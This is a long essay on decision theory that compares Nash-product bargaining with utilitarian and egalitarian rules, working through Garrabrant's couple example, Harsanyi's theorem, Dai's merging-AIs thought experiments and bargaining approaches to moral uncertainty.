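*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), the first essay in the series, begins with the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which someone chooses for a whole society after forgetting who they are. A utilitarian in this position maximizes the average expected utility of everyone they might turn out to be, while an egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever would be worst off.

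These rules can require up to three kinds of information: the probability of being each person, the zero point of each person's utility, and its scale. The utilitarian needs the probabilities and scales but not the zero points, because moving a zero point adds the same constant to every option's total. The egalitarian needs the zero points and scales but not the probabilities. Garrabrant sees some hope of finding the probabilities and zero points, but says he has no idea how to find the scales, which both rules need.

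The wrong scale can turn anyone into what philosophers call a "utility monster", a being whose claims take priority over everyone else's. Garrabrant gives two examples from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from each cookie, so the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and the egalitarian devotes almost all resources to him because even the best possible world gives him only a tiny amount of utility.

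Suppose an ordinary person and a monster divide a budget of 1, and the ordinary person's utility equals their share. If Cookie Monster's utility is 1,000 times his share, the sum of utilities is highest when he gets the whole budget. If Oscar's utility is a thousandth of his share, the worst-case rule gives him 99.9 percent of the budget to equalize the two utilities. With equal weights and fallbacks of zero, maximizing the Nash product splits the budget in half in both cases.

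### A scale on which both rules agree

Suppose the weights and the zero points are known, lotteries are available, and some option gives everyone positive utility. Garrabrant shows that the utilities can then be scaled so that maximizing their sum and applying the worst-case rule both lead to the Nash solution.

1. Start with any scale and find the Nash solution, which gives everyone positive utility.
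2. Divide each person's utility function by the utility that person gets from this option. Everyone now gets exactly 1, and by scale invariance the option is still the Nash solution.
3. Take any other option and divide each person's gain by the same person's gain at the Nash solution. As the proof of the floor for each component showed, the weighted average of these ratios is at most 1. On the new scale the ratios are simply the utilities, so no option has a weighted average above 1, and the utilitarian can do no better than the Nash solution.
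4. If some option gave everyone more than 1, its weighted average would also be above 1. So the egalitarian can do no better either.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that on some scale an option gives everyone a utility of 1 and no option has a weighted average above 1. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so no option has an average logarithm above zero. The option that gives everyone 1 has an average logarithm of zero, so it is the Nash solution. The two rules can agree on an option that gives everyone equal utility only if that option is the Nash solution.

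The agreement is weaker when the frontier is flat. In the budget example, the Nash shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the agent divides welfare's utility by 0.6, knowledge's by 0.3 and wilderness's by 0.1. These divisors cancel the weights, so the weighted sum equals the total amount spent. Every division of the full budget therefore gets the same score, even if wilderness gets nothing. Only the worst-case rule picks out the Nash shares, so the egalitarian half of the argument is what protects wilderness on the kind of frontier that endangers minor values.

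The scale also depends on what is feasible. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the Nash solution was about 4.12 units of happiness and 1.41 of beauty. A weighted sum in the original units picks that point only if its weights are about 0.87 and 0.13. A different set of options would require different weights. A utilitarian who believes there is a fact about how one person's happiness compares with another's will object that the comparison should determine the choice, not be derived from it. The argument is more persuasive to someone who thinks there is no such fact.

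Economists knew the theorem long before 2022. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Lloyd Shapley (1967) proposed that an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. Vladimir Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, credits the 1969 version of Shapley's paper with linking this idea to the Nash solution, and Menahem Yaari with naming the two criteria "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" in 1981. Matveenko also proves the result for unequal weights, where each player's multiplier in the utilitarian sum equals their multiplier in the egalitarian rule times their bargaining power.

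Matveenko also asks whether an arbitrator could find the right scale by alternating between the two rules. The arbitrator starts at some point on the frontier and finds the multipliers for which that point maximizes the weighted sum. Using those multipliers, the arbitrator moves to the point where the multiplied utilities are equal, then repeats the process. Suppose the frontier is *xᵖ* + *yᵖ* = 1 and the players have equal power, so that the Nash solution has *x* = *y*. If *p* is 1.5 and *x* starts at four times *y*, the ratio of *x* to *y* goes from 4 to 0.5, then 1.41, then 0.84, and approaches 1. If *p* is 3, it goes from 4 to 1/16 and then to 256. The process converges only when *p* is below 2, so a scale that satisfies both rules can exist even when this process fails to find it.

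### Parties inside one person

Garrabrant applies the same reasoning to the conflicting desires of a single person. Someone whose desires are weighted two thirds toward saving the world and one third toward playing video games might divide their time in that proportion. He suggests that people evolved to think this way. In support, he notes that Kelly bettors end up with nearly all the money in a long series of bets, and that people tend to be averse to risk. But he has not studied the data closely, and he calls some of his arguments weak.

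The veil of ignorance is harder to apply to the values within one person. A person might have been born as someone else, but it is unclear what it would mean for them to have been their own love of wilderness. A weight of 0.1 on wilderness then measures how much the person cares about it, not the probability of being someone. The theorem still holds for such weights, but an agent has a reason to want the two rules to agree only if it thinks its minor values deserve fair treatment.

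Garrabrant also describes a case where multiplying gives nearly the same answer as adding. Suppose other people have already spent 1,000 units each on welfare, knowledge and wilderness, and an agent with one more unit wants to maximize the weighted product of the totals. The agent's unit changes each total by at most a tenth of a percent, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over so small a range. So the agent should give the whole unit to welfare, as it would under the weighted sum. Garrabrant replies that if the other donors reason the same way, the agent should not treat their spending as fixed, since they are in effect making the decision together. This reply is weaker when what others do is unrelated to what the agent does.

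### Alice, Bob and the independence axiom

Garrabrant rejects von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which requires that if an agent prefers one option to another, mixing the same chance of a third option into both doesn't change the preference. This axiom differs from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the product satisfies. Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent.

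Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will go to California if the offer comes. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in expectation.

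Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit the story.

| | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

The couple chooses Boston over Atlanta when those are the only options, but chooses the Atlanta plan once both plans include an 80 percent chance of California. Alice's expected gain is 10 percent higher under the Atlanta plan, while Bob's is only about 7 percent higher under the Boston plan. This reversal violates independence because adding the same chance of California to both options should not change which one the couple prefers.

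Decision theorists' standard objection to such preferences is that they allow a Dutch book, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. The couple first chooses the plan with Atlanta over the plan with Boston. Then the job falls through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston and pay. They end up in Boston with a penny less than if they had chosen the plan with Boston at the start.

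Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the trade. They chose a plan before they knew whether the offer would come, and they stick to it afterwards. Decision theorists call this being "updateless". Bob accepts Atlanta because he had a good chance of getting California. Garrabrant thinks they should choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed the possibility, as long as they would have agreed to that plan in advance.

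This answers the objection, but it makes the couple's choice depend on the past probability of an event that never happened. With the numbers in the table, they should move to Atlanta if the chance of an offer was above two thirds and to Boston if it was below one third. In between, they should let a lottery decide. Two couples with the same tastes and options could rightly make opposite choices because one husband had a better chance of a job that neither got. Each couple must also decide which past date to use, since the chance of an offer was different a month earlier.

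### Replies from decision theory

One critic of the example argues that the couple doesn't need to give up the independence axiom. They can include the job offer in the description of the outcome, so that "Atlanta after no offer" and "Boston after no offer" have their own utilities. A utility function that ranks Atlanta higher in that case leads to Garrabrant's plan, and an agent that maximizes its expected value satisfies every axiom. But this function works only for some probabilities. If the offer had a 20 percent chance instead of 80, the couple should rank Boston higher, so they would need a different utility function even though the facts in each outcome would be the same.

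Garrabrant's theorem leads to a better version of this reply. At the couple's chosen plan, Alice's expected gain is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2. If they multiply her utility by 1/2.2 and his by 1/8.2 and add the results, California scores about 2.13, Atlanta 1.49 and Boston 1.40. If they then maximize this sum, they will go to California if they can and otherwise to Atlanta, and their rule doesn't need to mention the offer. An agent can therefore use the product once to set the multipliers and then act as an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. It violates independence only in how it sets the multipliers, and in preferring a lottery when the frontier is flat and the options tie on the sum.

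Other critics appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with an example. One person likes apples, another likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first of two coin tosses, heads gives both people the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives the apple-lover an apple and the strawberry-lover a coconut, while tails gives the apple-lover a coconut and the strawberry-lover a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good under a Pareto principle for lotteries, which requires that a lottery at least as good for everyone be at least as good overall.

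If a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires, then the value of pleasing both people plus the value of pleasing neither equals the value of pleasing only the first plus the value of pleasing only the second. If pleasing neither is worth zero, the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two. One further step shows that pleasing one person is worth a fixed multiple of that person's utility. Together, these results give Harsanyi's conclusion that a group obeying the Pareto principle and the axioms of expected utility must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

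The product satisfies the Pareto principle, so it must violate the other assumption, independence. If a favourite fruit has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0, both tosses score ½. But each outcome of the second toss scores zero, so the toss scores higher than the average of its outcomes. Anyone who finds independence as compelling for groups as for individuals has to add utilities instead of multiplying them. But the theorem leaves the choice of weights open, and it doesn't protect a minor party on a flat frontier. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list Peter Diamond's 1967 paper among those that reject Harsanyi's premises. Diamond thought a society could reasonably prefer tossing a coin for a benefit to handing it to one person, and the product also ranks the toss higher when a prize is indivisible.

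Another difficulty is that Bob might be able to compensate Alice. If the offer fails, Bob gains 3 by moving to Boston instead of Atlanta, while Alice loses 1. If Bob could transfer utility to her one for one, he could give her 2, and both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum and then compensate the loser. He made the example about where the couple will spend the rest of their lives because compensation for such a large decision would be hard to arrange.

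*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which two people divide a pile of tokens that they can exchange for money at different rates. Suppose 100 tokens are worth $1 each to Alice and $3 each to Bob. Without payments, the equal-weight Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, so Alice gets $50 and Bob gets $150. With payments, Bob can cash in all the tokens for $300, and the Nash solution gives each of them $150. Alice gets three times as much and Bob loses nothing. The example supports including payments in the feasible set, not replacing the product. It hardly applies to an agent balancing wilderness against welfare, because the only money the agent could transfer between those values is the budget it is already dividing.

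One critic's most basic objection is to the word "rationality". A couple may have good reasons to use a procedure that violates the axioms, such as limited information or the need to keep both people honest. But the critic sees the procedure as a rule for making group decisions, and thinks that calling its results the couple's "preferences" wrongly suggests a conflict with expected utility theory. Garrabrant asks in return why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, since Bob is also made up of conflicting desires.

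How much Garrabrant's argument matters to a single agent depends on whether the agent's concerns each have a claim on the outcome, as two spouses do. If they do, it may be reasonable to violate independence in order to respect them all. If they are only considerations that the agent weighs in forming one overall preference, nobody is treated unfairly when a minor one loses, and the case for adding is much stronger. Garrabrant's example doesn't settle which view is right, because its appeal depends on there being two people.

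### AIs that would refuse to merge

A similar problem comes up when separate agents decide whether to become one. In July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in *trade or merge?* that two AIs that want to cooperate might do better to merge than to trade. Companies can do either, but a merged company has to keep its managers and staff working for the owners' goals. Two AIs could avoid much of that difficulty by building a third AI to serve them both and giving it their resources.

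Two months later, Dai pointed out a problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war. If they build an AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less promising goal can predict this and will refuse to merge. Dai concluded that this AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 percent chance of success.

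The equal-weight product gives that answer if both fallbacks are zero. Suppose the merged AI pursues paperclips with probability *q* and staples otherwise. Each utility is then the probability that the AI pursues the goal times the goal's chance of success. The chances of success only multiply the product by a constant, so the best *q* is ½ even if paperclips are somewhat easier to make.

But the merged AI itself doesn't have to multiply utilities. The two AIs could toss a coin that both trust and then build an ordinary maximizer of the winner's utility. More generally, they can reach any point on the Pareto frontier by building a maximizer of some weighted sum of their utilities, as long as they use a lottery where the frontier is flat. The loser of a coin toss gets nothing from keeping the agreement, so it has a strong incentive to back out unless the AIs can bind themselves beforehand.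 Dai's example therefore shows that a sum with fixed weights can be a bad contract, but not that a merged AI has to violate independence once the contract is in place.

Dai's other example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. They favour different combinations, and each is 90 percent sure of its own. On its own, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45 percent chance, so it expects only 1.35 from either and tries neither. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge. Averaging the beliefs causes this problem, not adding the utilities. If the merged AI judged each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, both the sum and the product would favour trying both guesses.

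An online reconstruction of Garrabrant's theory from December 2025 considers what happens when groups that already use the product merge. If each group's score is measured from zero, the product across groups is the same as one large product over all the members. But a group that can secure something without the others has a fallback above zero, and measuring its score from that fallback can give a different result. Suppose three people with equal weights and linear utilities can divide a budget of 1 if they all cooperate, and each would get nothing alone. A single bargain with a fallback of zero gives each of them a third. Now suppose two of them have formed a group that could secure 0.2 for each member without the third person. If the group bargains as one party with two thirds of the weight, its members get 0.4 each and the third person gets 0.2.

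## Whether the product is taken over averages, outcomes or whole plans

If Dai's two AIs toss a coin to decide what a merged AI should pursue, both count as well served under the Nash product, although one will get nothing. A single agent that uses the product to look after its minor values has the same problem. It must decide whether a minor value needs a fair chance or a share of the actual outcome, and whether to settle its choices one at a time or all together. Philosophers faced both questions when they applied the Nash rule to moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory is true.

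### Moral theories as bargainers

Bostrom (2009) suggested picturing the competing theories as a parliament, though he didn't think the metaphor was exactly right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and make the bargaining precise. They treat every theory that the person finds at all credible as a party to the negotiation. Each theory's utility function is its "choiceworthiness" function, which measures how strongly the theory favours each option, and its weight is the person's credence in it, or how probable she thinks it is. She then chooses the option with the largest Nash product.

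The main rival is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, the sum weighted by credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, apply it to a donor called Jane. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good spent on deworming pills as on soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. If she spends *d* percent of her money on deworming, expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*d*, so she should spend everything on deworming. If each theory's gain is measured from its worst possible outcome, the Nash product is highest when *d* is 60.

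Supporters of the sum argue that expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so we should handle uncertainty about morality the same way. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jane's calculation needs a common unit for the two theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. Some defenders of the sum construct a unit by giving every theory the same range, or the same variance, across the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this version as their main standard of comparison.

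In their 2019 draft they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut. The published 2024 version is milder. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it as finding that the approach is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior". The draft's conclusion is based on two objections, that the rule avoids moral risk in a dubious way and that its advice depends on how much of a person's life she treats as a single decision.

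### A fair chance or a share

Suppose an agent has two components with equal weights and fallbacks of zero. Option A gives them utilities of 1 and 0, option B gives them 0 and 1, and option C gives them 0.4 each. Because equal exponents don't affect the ranking, we can rank the options by the plain product.

The standard Nash rule averages each component's value over the possible outcomes, then multiplies the averages. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each component an average of 0.5, so its product is 0.25, while C's is 0.16. The agent therefore tosses the coin, and one component is certain to end up with nothing. The Nash solution guarantees each component a minimum only on average, which doesn't protect the one that loses the toss.

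An agent could instead take the product within each outcome and then average the results. Heads and tails both have a product of zero, so the toss scores zero and C wins with 0.16.

This ensures that neither component ends up with nothing, but it lowers the average for both. Each component averages 0.5 under the toss and gets 0.4 from C, so choosing C violates the Pareto principle for lotteries. The agent would still choose C if it gave each component only 0.01, or any other positive amount. The agent does satisfy the independence axiom, because it maximizes the average of a single number attached to each outcome. By Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who multiplies has to give up one of these two principles.

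If the agent multiplies before averaging, it also matters that the exponents sum to 1. For example, suppose a fair coin toss gives both components 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while another option gives both 0.6 for sure. The sure option has the higher average on both components, but the plain product wrongly ranks the toss higher, since the toss averages 0.5 and the sure option scores 0.36. The geometric mean ranks them correctly, scoring the sure option 0.6 and the toss 0.5.

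Outcomes in which the agent can't keep a component above zero cause more trouble. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a fire will destroy all the wilderness, whatever the agent does. An agent that multiplies first scores every outcome with a fire at zero, so when planning for a fire it has no reason to spend the budget on welfare instead of wasting it. An agent that averages first does have a reason, because wilderness still has a positive average and more welfare after a fire therefore raises the product.

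If C is unavailable, multiplying first gives no guidance, because A, B and every lottery between them score zero. They would still tie if one component had a weight of 0.99. An agent that averages first can toss a coin between A and B, which scores above zero, but if it can't use lotteries, it also scores both options at zero.

The two methods agree when there is a good enough compromise. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, the third option gives each theory 0.7 instead of 0.4, and the standard rule selects it for any credences between 0.3 and 0.7. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a more concrete case, in which a mine is flooding with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or block neither shaft, in which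 case six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. A fair toss between the first two options is worth 15 on the equal-status theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both theories favour it over the toss. (The paper's own table has 16 and 8, which don't match the number of survivors but lead to the same choice.)

### Splitting a donation or tossing a coin for it

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate how the standard rule treats risk with two acts, two equally likely states of the world and two equally credible theories. Act *a* is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in one state, and these values are swapped in the other. Act *b* is worth 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second in both states. The acts have the same expected choiceworthiness, but *a* gives each theory an average of 1.5, while *b* gives them averages of 2 and 1.

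With fallbacks of zero and exponents of ½, the Nash product of *a* is √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5, and *b*'s is √(2 × 1), or about 1.41. The 2019 draft gives 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products, so the ranking is the same. The rule selects *a*, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe as morally safe. But in either state, *a* gives one theory 2 and the other 1, just as *b* does. An agent that multiplied before averaging over states would score both acts 1.41 and have no reason to choose between them.

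The same feature underlies their main objection. James has a fixed sum to give to poverty relief or animal welfare. He is sure of the facts but torn between a theory on which animal suffering counts for little and one on which the animal charity is far better. Suppose each theory's utility is linear in the money its cause receives, and the fallback is each theory's worst available result. As with Jane's money, the Nash rule then splits the sum in proportion to his credences, while the weighted sum gives it all to one cause unless the two tie.

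The Nash product is the same whether James splits the money or tosses a coin, weighted by his credences, and sends the whole sum to the winner. Many people feel drawn to splitting in such cases, which seems to favour bargaining, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that they would be just as happy to toss. They infer that either the utilities in these cases aren't linear, so that the weighted sum can recommend splitting too, or splitting isn't really better.

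This is a good objection to the rule as an explanation of why people split, but a weaker reason to return to the sum. In the budget example, the sum is certain to leave wilderness with nothing, while the lottery gives it a 10 percent chance of the whole budget. Anyone who dislikes the lottery because wilderness will probably lose has more reason to dislike the sum.

Splitting and the lottery score the same, so the agent could break the tie in favour of splitting. But if dividing the budget among three causes wastes even 1 percent of the money, the shares fall to 0.594, 0.297 and 0.099, while the lottery's averages stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule then recommends the lottery, which gives wilderness nothing nine times in ten. Diminishing returns favour splitting, because several components with moderate shares then get more total utility than one component with everything.

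Many small lotteries are much safer than one large one. If the agent divides the budget into 100 parts and holds a separate lottery for each, the expected share for wilderness is still a tenth of the money, but its chance of getting nothing falls from 90 percent to about 0.003 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a similar defence for a whole population. If many donors each toss a weighted coin, the total will be close to a proportional split. They reply that this defence uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that it is better to settle what one person should do before asking which policy works well when everyone follows it.

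Some decisions can't be divided into parcels. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man called George in front of it. The bystander has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires the push and 90 percent credence in one that forbids it. If a lottery decides, George has a 10 percent chance of being pushed. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

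They therefore offer an alternative, in which the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This spares George, but it removes the protection that the lottery gave the smaller component. If the agent settles every indivisible choice this way, one at a time, it will overrule a component with a weight of 0.1 whenever a component with a weight of 0.9 disagrees, however little the choice matters to the larger one. The smaller component can do better only if the agent considers several choices together.

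### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other complaint is about how many choices to combine. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to work on preventing human extinction or to homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction work. The common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. Each pair in the table gives the utilitarian theory's value first.

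| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, she should let the two die and fund the extinction work, which gives each theory 9. With the fallback at −10 for both, each theory gains 19, so the product is 361, and no lottery gives a higher one.

If she treats it as two decisions, neither contains a compromise. Each has two options on which the theories disagree, and the credences are equal, so under the Nash rule she tosses a fair coin each time. The two tosses give each theory an average of 0, and the product of the gains is 100. They also leave a one in four chance that she will kill someone and give the money to the homeless, which is worth −9 on both theories.

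The two tosses ignore how much each issue matters. In a choice between two options, a rule that doesn't depend on units can take account of which option a theory favours, but not how strongly. When Jenny combines the choices, she can compare the stakes within each theory and follow each theory on the issue where its stakes are higher. On the utilitarian theory, this is 0.5 units worse than the two tosses on the killing and 9.5 units better on the donation. On the common-sense theory, it is 0.5 units worse on the donation and 9.5 units better on the killing.

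Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. They argue that the only model that isn't arbitrary is the largest one, which covers everything the agent will ever decide, and that nobody can use it. A practical rule should therefore give roughly the same advice for small models as for large ones. They think expected choiceworthiness does this, as long as the theories agree that the issues are separable.

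That holds if the theories' units are fixed in advance. In the table, killing the one adds 1 on the utilitarian theory and subtracts 19 on the other, so Jenny should let the two die. Funding the extinction work adds 19 and subtracts 1, so she should fund it. But the version of expected choiceworthiness that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use as their standard has to construct its units from a set of options. If Jenny gives both theories the same range within each choice, differences of 1 and 19 both become the full range, and the options tie. The sum then permits all four combinations, including the one worth −9 on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention in a note that normalized expected choiceworthiness also has a small-worlds problem. So the problem arises for any method that resets its units for each choice, and it isn't a reason to add instead of multiplying.

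### Bargaining over what one can decide

One early reply was that the problem is practical rather than a flaw in the idea of bargaining. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a student with 40 percent credence in a theory that prioritizes reducing existential risk and 60 percent in one that prioritizes reducing poverty. The student has to choose where to donate and whether to work in AI safety or international development. Time and money do five times as much good in AI safety according to the first theory, and twice as much good in fighting poverty according to the second. If the student bargains over each choice separately, the rule splits both the donations and the career 40 to 60, but a career split between the two fields is unlikely to achieve much.

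Bargaining over the career and the donations together gives a more sensible result. If the two are equally valuable and each theory's gain is measured from its worst case, the Nash solution puts 0.8 of the 2 available units into AI safety. The student can achieve this by working in international development and giving 80 percent of the donations to AI safety. Plant argues that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and that this complexity is no reason to adopt a simplistic rule.

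Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a principle, which they call "decisionism", for how large the model should be. They suggest that an agent's options at any moment are the plans it can decide on at that moment. Almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations, so she should bargain over all four and arrive at 9 for each theory. The largest model doesn't apply, because almost nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life. They are cautiously optimistic that a principle of this kind solves the problem.

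It does make the choice of model less arbitrary, but the advice then depends on the agent's mental capacity. If Jenny learned about the donation only after deciding whether to kill, she would have to make that decision by tossing a coin, while someone with the same credences who had foreseen the donation would not.

The principle also needs a rule about what happens after a plan has begun. Suppose Jenny decides on the joint plan and lets the two die. She can now decide only about the donation, and if she bargains over that alone, she tosses a coin. The utilitarian theory then averages −0.5 and the common-sense theory 9.5. Two separate tosses from the start would have been better for the utilitarian theory, because the first issue has already gone against it and the second now goes its way only half the time. The joint plan is worth making only if Jenny treats it as binding, as Alice and Bob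 do when they move to Atlanta.

The issues can still be settled in sequence. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* compares negotiating all the issues at once with settling them one by one and carrying nothing out until all are settled. It proves that the Nash solution is the only one that gives the same result either way and also satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a monotonicity condition. Jenny can therefore think about the killing first, provided she judges each answer by the complete package it would lead to.

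She can also do the joint calculation once and keep the multipliers it implies. This is the method that turned Garrabrant's couple into ordinary maximizers of expected utility. Both theories gain 19 at the joint solution, so they get equal multipliers. She can then make each choice correctly on its own by adding the two theories' values, without flipping a coin or bargaining again. An agent with many decisions ahead could use a rough estimate of how much each component stands to gain overall, and revise it occasionally. On a flat frontier, the agent would still need the product to break ties.

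For an agent that can plan much further ahead than a person, decisionism leads towards the grand model that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered impractical. Such an agent could find trades between its components that a person would miss. It would also have less need for lotteries, because planning across many choices can give each component an actual share instead of a fair chance. Suppose it faces the choice among A, B and C ten times. Choosing A five times and B five times gives each component a total of 5 for certain, while choosing C every time gives each a total of 4. If the agent applies them to these totals, multiplying first and averaging first both favour splitting the choices evenly between A and B.

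Planning across uncertain events can have the opposite effect. Suppose welfare and wilderness have equal weights and fallbacks of zero, and the agent will have a budget of 1 in each of two equally likely futures. Each unit spent on welfare yields 3 in one future and 1 in the other, while each unit spent on wilderness yields 1 in both. An agent that waits to see which future it is in will split the budget equally in either case, so welfare will average 1 and wilderness 0.5.

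An agent that can commit in advance does better on average. It gives the whole budget to welfare in the future where welfare is cheap to promote, and the whole budget to wilderness in the other future. Welfare's average rises to 1.5 and wilderness's stays at 0.5, so the standard Nash rule favours this plan. But there is an even chance that wilderness will get nothing, and the agent must stick to the plan when that happens. If the agent multiplied the two values within each future before averaging, it would split the budget equally in both futures and give up the extra welfare. The danger is greatest when one uncertain event affects the whole budget. With many regions whose circumstances varied independently, wilderness would almost certainly get a good number of them.

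In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai considers a trade of this kind across possible universes. A total utilitarian, or the utilitarian part of someone with mixed moral views, might reason that our universe has few resources compared with others that could exist, so it should have agreed to give up influence here in exchange for influence in the larger ones. Perhaps it should now act as if it had made that deal. A component could then lose all its influence over the only universe the agent can affect, even though the bargain was fair on average. Dai notes that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument. A component that values wilderness only in this universe has a simpler reason to refuse, since influence over other universes is worth nothing to it.

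## Choosing the disagreement point

The Nash rule multiplies gains, so an agent needs a starting point to measure them from. So far that has mostly been zero, or the worst result a component could get. When people bargain, their situation usually determines the starting point, which is what each would have without a deal. If Bill and Jack can't agree on a swap, each keeps his own things, and a seller who can't agree on a price keeps the house.

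Welfare and wilderness have no such fallback. If they "fail to agree", the agent still has to spend its budget somehow, and nothing about either value determines how. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly argue that because bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without a deal. Plant, who is keener on bargaining, agrees. The agent therefore has to choose the disagreement point. That choice favours the components with the least to gain from an agreement, and it rules out every option that would leave some component below its fallback.

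### What a better fallback is worth

With linear utilities and a budget of 1, the effect is easy to calculate. Each component first gets its fallback. The rest of the money is then a smaller budget in which every component starts from zero, and the product divides it in proportion to the weights:

share = fallback + weight × (1 − the sum of all fallbacks).

Two components with equal weights and fallbacks of zero get 0.5 each. If the first has a fallback of 0.6 and the second still has zero, only 0.4 is left to divide. The first then gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.2, even though their weights are still equal.

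For a minor component, the fallback can matter more than the weight. In the three-way budget, wilderness has a weight of 0.1 and gets 0.1 of the money when all the fallbacks are zero. If its fallback rises to 0.2, its share rises to 0.28, while welfare drops to 0.48 and knowledge to 0.24. Its share rises by nine tenths of any increase in its fallback. Raising its weight from 0.10 to 0.12 with all the fallbacks at zero would add only 0.02 to its share, so an agent has more reason to deliberate over the fallbacks than over a weight adjustment of that size.

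Fallbacks can be so high that no option meets them all. Suppose two components each have a fallback of 0.6. No division of the budget gives both of them that much, so the rule excludes every option. If the agent ignored the exclusion and multiplied the gains over the fallbacks anyway, an even split would score (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01, while throwing away the whole budget would score (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36.

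The rule also gives no guidance if one component can't gain anything. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a malaria charity asks him for the money. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits him to give the money or keep it, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it. They treat the common-sense theory as indifferent, so its gain, and therefore the product, is zero whatever George does. They stipulate that he may give everything, or give only a share that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car.

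That result would suit George, but it conflicts with Pareto optimality, one of the axioms they adopt. Giving everything is better on Singer's theory and no worse on the other, so Pareto optimality requires it. When a component can't gain, a more consistent repair is to hold it at its fallback and maximize the product of the other components' gains.

### The worst available result

One natural candidate is the anti-utopia point, which assigns each component the worst utility it could get from any available option. In the budget example, the worst result for each component is to get no money, so this point puts every fallback at zero. No single option has to be that bad for every component. In Jenny's choice about killing and donating, the worst value on each theory was −10, but none of her four options was worth −10 on both.

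However, an option nobody would choose can move this disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who runs a grant-making programme and receives four applications. He divides his credence between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
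| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

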